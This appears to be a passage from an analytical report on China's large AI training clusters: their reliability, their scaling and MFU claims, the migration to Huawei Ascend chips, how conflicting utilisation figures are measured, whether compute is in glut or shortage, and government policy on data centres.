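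A failure wastes time mainly because the cluster must restart and redo the work since its last checkpoint. Wan and colleagues mention 30 minutes as a typical interval between checkpoints and say that a restart at the scale of 10,000 GPUs often takes more than ten. On average, a failure then destroys 15 minutes of work and adds ten minutes of waiting. At Meta's failure rate, that would waste 15% of the cluster's time. Saving more often reduces the lost work but can slow training. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, conventional saving stopped training for 13 seconds each time, and saving after every step cut the training speed by more than half. ByteDance copies the data in the background while training continues, so each save stops the job for only 0.02 seconds and reduces its speed by less than 1%.

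Faults can also go undetected during an uninterrupted run. More than 10% of the incidents in ByteDance's three-month survey produced no clear error message. Some faulty chips compute wrong results, and Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of those cases.

China Mobile could settle the question by publishing the number of cards in the 22-day job, the share of time spent on productive training, and every restart, including automatic ones. Even if the 22-day figure is accurate, it is short of the 30 days the industry ministry had asked researchers to reach by 2026.

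### Scaling efficiency and MFU

China Mobile also claims a scaling efficiency above 90% at Hohhot. This compares the cluster with a smaller version of itself:

scaling efficiency = speed of 10,000 cards ÷ (10 × speed of 1,000 cards)

MFU measures a cluster's useful computation as a share of its chips' theoretical peak. If 1,000 cards run at 20% MFU and 10,000 run at 18%, the scaling efficiency is 90%, though the larger cluster wastes more than four-fifths of its peak compute. If MFU on another cluster of the same cards falls from 50% to 40% over the same expansion, its scaling efficiency is only 80%, but it trains a model more than twice as fast as the first.

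*BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that a team mostly from Tsinghua University tested on clusters of 128 to 12,288 GPUs. MFU averaged 32.9% across all sizes and reached 35% on the largest, so efficiency barely changed as the cluster grew, but the system used only about a third of the GPUs' peak compute. The team trained larger models on larger clusters, which is a looser test of scaling than running the same model throughout.

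The choice of baseline can distort scaling efficiency too. Huawei reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that its first setup processed 0.61 million tokens a second on about 4,000 NPUs, and an improved one processed 1.46 million on about 6,000. The improved setup was 2.4 times as fast with 1.5 times as many cards, which gives a "scaling efficiency" of 160%. The speedup beyond what the added cards would provide came from better software, which raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0%. The 90% figure for Hohhot comes without a baseline, so readers can infer little from it about how fast the cluster trains.

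### Models trained on Chinese cards

| Model or test | Cards | Work | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | 8,192 Ascend | Pretraining, 135 billion parameters | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | About 6,000 Ascend | Training, 718 billion parameters | 30% |
| TeleChat2 family (China Telecom) | Up to about 8,000 Ascend | Training | Unknown |
| Xing 4 (China Telecom) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pretraining, 285 billion parameters | Unknown |
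| BaGuaLu-2 (Tsinghua) | 12,288, maker unnamed | Speed tests, 1.04 trillion parameters | 35% |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | About 50,000, maker unnamed | Training, 1.6 trillion parameters | Unknown; perhaps 10–20% (inferred below) |

All these figures come from the developers or from the teams that built the software.

Pangu Ultra is the strongest evidence that Chinese cards can train a large model efficiently. Its MFU of 52% is slightly above the range that CAICT considers good. Huawei started from 43% and gained the rest partly by letting cards send finished pieces of a calculation while still computing the others. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the model read 13.2 trillion tokens:

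6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion = 1.07 × 10^25 operations

That is half of what SemiAnalysis estimated for GPT-4.

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most leading models now use the MoE design, which is harder to run on a cluster because cards must constantly send tokens to whichever card holds the right sub-network. Zhai and colleagues found that in 2.9% of steps, some cards received up to 2.6 times the average traffic, which can overfill a card's memory and crash the job. On 512 GPUs, recovering from a crash took 284 seconds, and settings cautious enough to prevent crashes cut MFU from 30.0% to 24.6%. Huawei's 30% MFU for Pangu Ultra MoE is in the same range.

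*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a series of models that China Telecom trained on Ascend chips, ranging from 105 billion to over a trillion parameters. The company trained an older TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s, so it moved to Chinese chips and to a much larger scale at about the same time. Its main results for Xing 4 are relative speed gains, which can't be converted into an MFU.

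Only two entries in the table exceed 10,000 cards. BaGuaLu-2 reports speed tests rather than the training of a finished model, and identifies the hardware only as "our vendor's GPU". The card has 64 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 480 trillion operations a second. No Nvidia training chip matches those specifications, so the card is probably Chinese.

Meituan said it trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. The company has not named the chip, but 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) identifies it as Ascend and says that pretraining took a little over a month. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, says that the model was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, using about 48 billion parameters for each, and that no training problem forced the team to return to an earlier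 checkpoint.

These numbers imply about 1.0 × 10^25 operations. If 50,000 cards worked for 30 days, each averaged about 78 trillion operations a second, 10% of the peak of an Ascend 910C. The true rate may be higher, because some cards may have been idle or doing other work. The model card reports "millions of accelerator-hours", which could mean fewer than the 36 million that 50,000 cards supply in 30 days. The estimate also leaves out the extra arithmetic that long texts require.

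Meituan may also have counted each chip as two. The Ascend 910 package in *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on physics simulation, contains two processors, or dies, each with its own 64 gigabytes of memory. If Meituan's 50,000 "chips" were dies, the estimate rises to about 20%. Some users evidently count dies. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes 128 Ascend 910Cs in eight servers, or 16 per server, although Huawei's standard 910C server holds eight packages. The choice of unit also affects which clusters meet the 10,000-card threshold. Xing 4's 8,192 cards fall below it, but they contain 16,384 dies if China Telecom counted packages.

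### Supernodes

Huawei and its rivals try to make up for weaker chips with supernodes, which extend the fast links inside a server from eight cards to dozens, hundreds or thousands.

This gives engineers more freedom to divide a model. They can spread a layer or a set of MoE sub-networks over many more cards before traffic reaches the slow network. They may also be able to drop the assembly line of stages and its idle time. China Telecom dropped it for Xing 4 by spreading the model's stored data to suit the fast and slow links, and gained 16.1% in speed.

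Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that its peak performance is about 1.7 times that of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. But it draws almost four times the power, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. It also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. That is 18 per chip, and any of them can fail. Using more power to get more performance suits China better than it would most countries, because China has plenty of electricity and can't freely buy the best chips.

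On 17 September 2026 Huawei released a supernode with up to 4,096 Ascend 960 cards. Programs can address the cards' memory as one pool. 东方财富网's *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026) gives the supernode's peak as 8 EFLOPS in FP8, or just under 2 PFLOPS per card, about the same as an Nvidia H100 from 2022. Huawei's rotating chairman, whose company sells the equipment for clusters of 100,000 cards, said at the same event that clusters of that size had become standard for training the leading models with around ten trillion parameters.

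### Moving from CUDA

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which comes with fast, tested code for a model's basic operations, known as operators. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN. A developer who moves to Ascend has to check that every operator exists, runs fast enough and gives correct results, and write any that are missing.

Meituan began this work in 2023. 数智前线 reports that its engineers wrote operators for several parts of LongCat-2.0 and rewrote basic ones to make them more precise, whereas developers on Nvidia chips can usually get such code ready-made. The speech-technology company iFlytek, which built its first 10,000-card Ascend platform with Huawei, needed even more help. At the peak, more than 1,000 engineers worked on the project at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei, a level of support few customers can expect.

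The gap remained in 2026. That July, an Ascend cluster with more than 10,000 cards opened in Shaoguan, Guangdong province. In *大湾区首个“国芯训国模”万卡智算集群韶关上线*, 唐 (2026) listed the industry's long-standing problems as difficult adaptation to domestic hardware, too few operators for new kinds of models, and unstable training of very large ones. Running trained models also takes extra work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, as a separate codebase that matches only some of the features available on CUDA.

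Developers also change their models to suit the chip. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs before settling on Pangu Ultra MoE. China Telecom found that the 910C is strong at multiplying large matrices but weaker at the smaller operations between them, so it gave its Xing 4 model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. This is easiest for a company starting a model from scratch. A company that already has a good model and working code on Nvidia chips has more to lose by switching, which may be why DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Nvidia hardware in 2026 and adapted it to Ascend only for customer use.

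## How much of the capacity is used?

There is no reliable figure for how much of China's AI computing capacity is in use. National rates published for 2025 and 2026 range from about 30% to 71%, largely because they measure different things.

### What the rates measure

The industry ministry publishes the highest rate. At the end of June 2026, 71.4% of the racks in China's computing facilities held equipment, according to 新华社's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). This rate, called rack occupancy (上架率), covers all types of data centre, including those that host websites and company records. A rack counts as occupied even if nobody uses the servers in it.

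The card-hour use rate is much lower. CAICT put it at 36.8% for 2025, with 1.4 billion card-hours used out of 3.8 billion supplied, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the business news site 虎嗅. The article also cites the AI institute of the server maker Inspur, which put the average use rate of intelligent computing centres at about 30%. Other writers present the 30% as GPU utilisation, and none explains how Inspur measured it.

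| Measure | Published rate | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 71.4% (June 2026) | Racks with equipment in them, in all data centres | Whether the equipment does any work |
| Card-hour use rate | 36.8% (2025) | Hours of card time used | How powerful the cards are and how hard they work |
| GPU utilisation | About 30% | How busy installed chips are | Empty racks |
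| Booking rate | 92% (Shenzhen, March 2026) | Capacity under contract | Whether customers use what they booked |

Tencent Cloud also puts average GPU utilisation below 30%, and one of its managers, 张晋, explained how the company gets there. 科技四少's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) gives his formula. The chips have work for about half of their capacity, and they run at about 60% of their rated speed:

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

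By this formula, half the capacity is idle and another 20% is lost because busy chips run slowly. Even a centre that was full day and night would score only 60%. Better software could partly fix the slow running without new customers. 科技四少 therefore overstates the idle share when it concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is wasted on idle machines.

The article also treats figures from Tencent, Inspur and CAICT as independent evidence of the same fact. The figures are close but measure different things, and Tencent Cloud competes with the centres it was describing.

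观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) cites a 1,000-card centre in western China with less than half its racks occupied and less than 30% of its installed server capacity in use. Multiplied together, these rates mean the centre used less than 15% of the capacity it was built to hold. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Even with all 1,000 cards installed and 30% of their capacity in use, that would be over 11 yuan for each card-hour used.

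### Testing the 36.8%

A year has 8,760 hours, so the 3.8 billion card-hours that CAICT counted equal about 434,000 cards running all year. CAICT (中国信通院) put national capacity at 788 EFLOPS in FP16 in the middle of 2025. If those 434,000 cards were all the cards in China:

788,000 PFLOPS ÷ 434,000 cards = 1.8 PFLOPS per card

An H100 peaks at about 1 PFLOPS in FP16 and an Ascend 910C at 0.8, and many of the cards in China are weaker than either. So CAICT's count almost certainly covers only part of the country's capacity. If the average card was as fast as a 910C, China had about 985,000 cards and CAICT counted 44% of them. If the average card was only as fast as an A100, CAICT counted 17%.

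The card numbers support the same conclusion. The 42 large clusters, with at least 420,000 cards between them, would account for nearly all the cards counted, leaving almost none for hundreds of smaller centres.

The missing cards are probably in clusters that internet companies run for themselves. Press articles credit the 3.8 billion figure to CAICT without naming a publication. It may come from CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a study of AI computing that customers rent over the internet, in which case it would describe the rental market. The wording weakly supports this. Both 虎嗅 and 科技四少 call the figure 共算量 ("shared computing"), though this may be a mistake for 供算量 ("computing supplied"), which sounds the same.

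This matters because companies' own clusters seem to be much busier. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle. If CAICT counted 44% of national capacity and the rest was 80% busy, the national rate would be about 61%. The 80% is a guess, but it shows that the national rate could be well above the 36.8% CAICT found. Several commentators have nevertheless used the 36.8% to claim that more than 60% of China's AI computing lies idle.

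### Are the largest clusters busier?

In *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, 郭进 (2026) of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences writes that sites with 10,000-card clusters generally have more than 70% of their racks occupied, but their server utilisation is only 25–40%. The best 1,000-card centres reach 60–85%, while most state-owned and western Chinese centres of that size are at 25–45%. 郭进 credits the ministry, CAICT, IDC and Inspur for the article's general data but gives no source for these figures.

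The 25–40% server utilisation figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of 郭进's article. He also says that centres with Nvidia or Ascend chips run at nearly full load, and that the telecom operators as a group make a profit from their computing centres. Many 10,000-card clusters belong to those operators or use those chips. The most likely explanation is that "server utilisation" includes how fast the chips run. Even a good MFU is only 40–50%, so a cluster that trained without a break could still show 40% utilisation. If he instead means the share of time in which servers have work, the largest clusters are about as idle as the weak local centres.

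Shenzhen's cluster looks far busier, with 92% of its capacity booked and contracts signed with about 50 institutions. The 92% figure comes from the Shenzhen Special Zone Daily, a local newspaper, and is repeated by Digital Today. But a robotics company might reserve 200 cards for a year and leave them idle half the time while it prepares data and fixes code, and the owner could still report them as fully booked. If customers book 92% of a cluster, run it 60% of the time and reach 40% of peak speed, they use 22% of its peak capacity. Shenzhen's booking rate could therefore be consistent with even the bottom of 郭进's range.

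The average Shenzhen contract is also small. If the 50 institutions share 92% of the new 11,000-PFLOPS phase, they average about 200 PFLOPS each, or some 250 Ascend 910Cs. One or two may have far more, but most are evidently renting a small part of the cluster.

Other owners also report high use rates. A centre in Ningbo claims more than 80%, and the computing company 并行科技 claims 90–95%. These figures show a Chinese centre can find customers, but owners of little-used centres have less reason to publish theirs.

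### From glut to shortage

Warnings of a glut were common by 2024. Pan's *Tech war* quoted Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Centre, a government research body, as saying in April 2024 that many local governments were building to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of demand. The article also gave a use rate below 5% for privately held servers, but that figure was for CPUs, the ordinary processors in any server, and is little guide to the use of AI cards.

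In July 2025 Reuters reported utilisation of around 20–30%, based on four sources. It also found more than 100 cancelled data-centre projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The cancellations suggest that local governments had begun to doubt the returns, but they are weaker evidence that existing centres were empty. State investment in the tenders Reuters reviewed rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

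JPMorgan's report *Beyond the Benchmarks* repeated a claim that 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle. 观察者网 objects that the estimate mixes AI centres with traditional hosting, cloud computing and supercomputers. Also, utilisation of 20% means that 80% of capacity is unused, not that 80% of centres are idle, since every centre could be running at 20%. 虎嗅's claim that more than half of China's 500 intelligent computing centres stand empty has a similar problem, because its evidence is an average.

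By 2026 the big AI companies were instead complaining of too little computing power. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because for long periods it could not buy the GPUs it wanted. Its cloud chief, 汤道生, said in 中国证券报's *算力网系统远比想象复杂* (2026) that the supply of computing power was still limiting growth in the use of its models. One leading model company stopped taking new subscribers as it neared its capacity limit, according to 经济日报's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026).

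虎嗅 traces the shortage to chip production. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced line, while demand for domestic AI chips is at least 4.2 million. This gap of almost 40% helps explain why Chinese companies rent computing power abroad.

Another widely used measure of the shortage is probably wrong, because its figure for demand seems to be a forecast of capacity. 郭进 compares 2,185 EFLOPS of capacity in June 2026 with an estimated demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for the year. But *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (赵婉婷, 2026) gives 2,576.5 EFLOPS as IDC and Inspur's forecast of China's capacity. By the industry ministry's count, capacity had already reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September.

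### Why some centres have no customers

Local officials can benefit from a centre that few people use. 虎嗅 points out that their superiors assess them on investment, racks and PFLOPS, all of which they can report on opening day. A company that needs computing power looks instead at card-hours, reliability and cost per million tokens. The centre can also go on the balance sheet of a local state-owned company and help it borrow.

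Some subsidies add to the problem. Hunan province covers 10% of equipment and software costs, up to 20 million yuan, for projects above 50 PFLOPS, the capacity of only about 63 Ascend 910C chips. Hubei's vouchers cover 10% of what users spend on computing, so a centre there needs customers before it can benefit.

半月谈's *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* (2026) describes a province that planned 1,200 PFLOPS of computing capacity for local demand of less than 200. 经济日报 reports that many projects began without a clear idea of who their customers would be, and that after construction local companies turned out to need far less capacity than planned.

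Utilisation also depends on the chip. 郭进 says that most centres with lesser-known GPU brands are idle, while those with Nvidia or Ascend chips have already sold even their planned capacity. Customers don't want to rewrite their software for a chip that few others use. Good engineers can sometimes raise utilisation. 经济日报 mentions a centre whose staff did not know the chip's software well. Its utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer sent a team to tune the system, then rose above 80% with no change to the site or hardware.

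Distance explains less of the unused capacity than it seems to. Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing but only 11% of demand, according to a market estimate 郭进 cites. He also says that data from some regions takes as long as 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. That is too slow for self-driving cars and for text chat, which CAICT says needs a delay of no more than about 50 milliseconds. But CAICT allows 200 milliseconds for generating images and video, and the delay to the user hardly matters for training. Light takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre and back, so much of the delay comes from the network and can be fixed. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has attracted many of the big technology companies with cheap power, official support and a location fairly close to Beijing.

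Demand has also moved from training towards inference. Many centres date from 2023 and 2024, when local governments expected companies to train their own large models. After DeepSeek released its models, more companies chose to use or adapt existing ones. Training now accounts for about a quarter of AI computing, according to 郭进. A training job can keep thousands of cards busy for weeks, but demand for inference rises and falls with users' working hours, and inference depends more on memory and bandwidth than on peak arithmetic speed. The cloud companies faced the same shift and still filled their machines. Customers and usable software seem to explain more of the difference between full and empty centres than location or the move to inference.

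### Does it pay to build early?

Idle capacity would be a smaller problem if demand soon caught up. China's daily token use, one measure of demand, rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to about 140 trillion in March 2026, according to a CAICT report covered in 新华网's *报告显示：我国算力全链条绿色化成效初显* (2026).

A rough estimate shows what that means for the hardware. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If every token went through a model the size of LongCat-2.0, which uses about 48 billion parameters at a time:

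2 × 48 billion × 140 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds = 156 EFLOPS

National capacity that month was 1,882 EFLOPS, so inference would have needed about 8% of it with chips running at peak speed. Chips run well below peak in inference. At a fifth of peak, the same work would occupy about 40% of the country's capacity, before any training. The true share may be lower because many tokens go through smaller models, but a few more doublings in token use could take up a lot of idle capacity.

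The chips in a 10,000-card cluster may lose their commercial value before the cluster pays for itself. 郭进 puts the payback period at six to eight years, with a high risk of losses in the first two or three. Companies often write off AI chips over about five years, and 科技四少 cites experts who think this could fall below two because Nvidia now releases a new generation every 12 months. A centre that waits two years for customers has lost 40% of its chips' five-year life.

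China Mobile's supernodes, at about 570,000 yuan a card, show how quickly this adds up:

| Useful life | Cost per card-hour, always in use | Cost per card-hour, 36.8% in use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13 yuan | 35 yuan |
| 3 years | 22 yuan | 59 yuan |

These costs cover only the purchase, without electricity or staff.

Older cards lose less of their value when chips are scarce. 郭进 reports that some high-end cards have been revalued at 70% of their original price after five years of use. An owner who bought popular cards early may therefore do well even after a slow start. Cards from a brand that customers avoided when it was new seem unlikely to hold their value in the same way.

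Empty racks waste much less money than idle chips, since buildings and power connections stay useful for longer. 虎嗅 describes a western computing park where a new hall for 100,000 domestic cards is less than 20% occupied. The park loses tens of millions of yuan a year. For comparison, 100 million yuan would buy only about 175 of China Mobile's supernode cards.

### Tighter approvals and a national network

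The state planning commission (NDRC) began a nationwide assessment of data centres in early 2025. According to Reuters, the commission tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted new projects to show an agreement to buy their computing power and a minimum utilisation rate. Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

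Beijing also restated that data centres should reach at least 60% utilisation, and barred new large ones in cities where existing centres were below 50%, The Strategist reports. The article doesn't specify how utilisation is measured, which matters because the national average is well above 60% by rack occupancy but far below it by card-hours. If officials check rack occupancy, a local government can meet the rule by installing servers that nobody uses.

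In October 2025 the NDRC went further, saying that in principle nobody should build new large data centres outside the national computing hubs. Construction continued, and in July 2026 work began on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre in Qingyang, which is in a hub, with 8,860 racks designed for a 100,000-card cluster. That month Jinan, which is not in a hub, was also promoting a computing network planned to the 100,000-card standard.

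The government wants a national network through which computing centres can sell capacity they don't use. The industry ministry has been working on it with the three telecom operators. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, said in 2025 that the aim was standardised connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028. Customers would state how much computing they needed, without having to consider which chips provided it. The ministry's approach is to connect the centres first and then form a network, while also building a market, according to CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026).

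By the end of July 2026, the national platform was monitoring 1,450 of China's 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59% (钛媒体, *截至7月底中国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, 2026). Selling a centre's capacity is much harder than monitoring it, and 经济日报 notes that owners still lack a trusted way to measure and settle what they sell through one another. The platform could at least produce a better utilisation figure than any now in circulation.

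A city-level platform in Wuxi had pooled 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centres by 2025, according to CAICT, but had served only 17 companies, for 24 million yuan in total. At the price in Guangxi's 2026 tender, that sum would pay for about 200 PFLOPS, or 6% of the pool. The rest wasn't necessarily idle, because the centres may also have sold capacity directly.

A network can send a small job to whichever centre has free cards. Combining scattered centres to train one large model is much harder. In a test, China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart with at least 95% of the effective computing power of a single cluster. But this was one operator using specially developed network technology, while many of the idle centres have different owners and chips and lack the fast links such a job needs.
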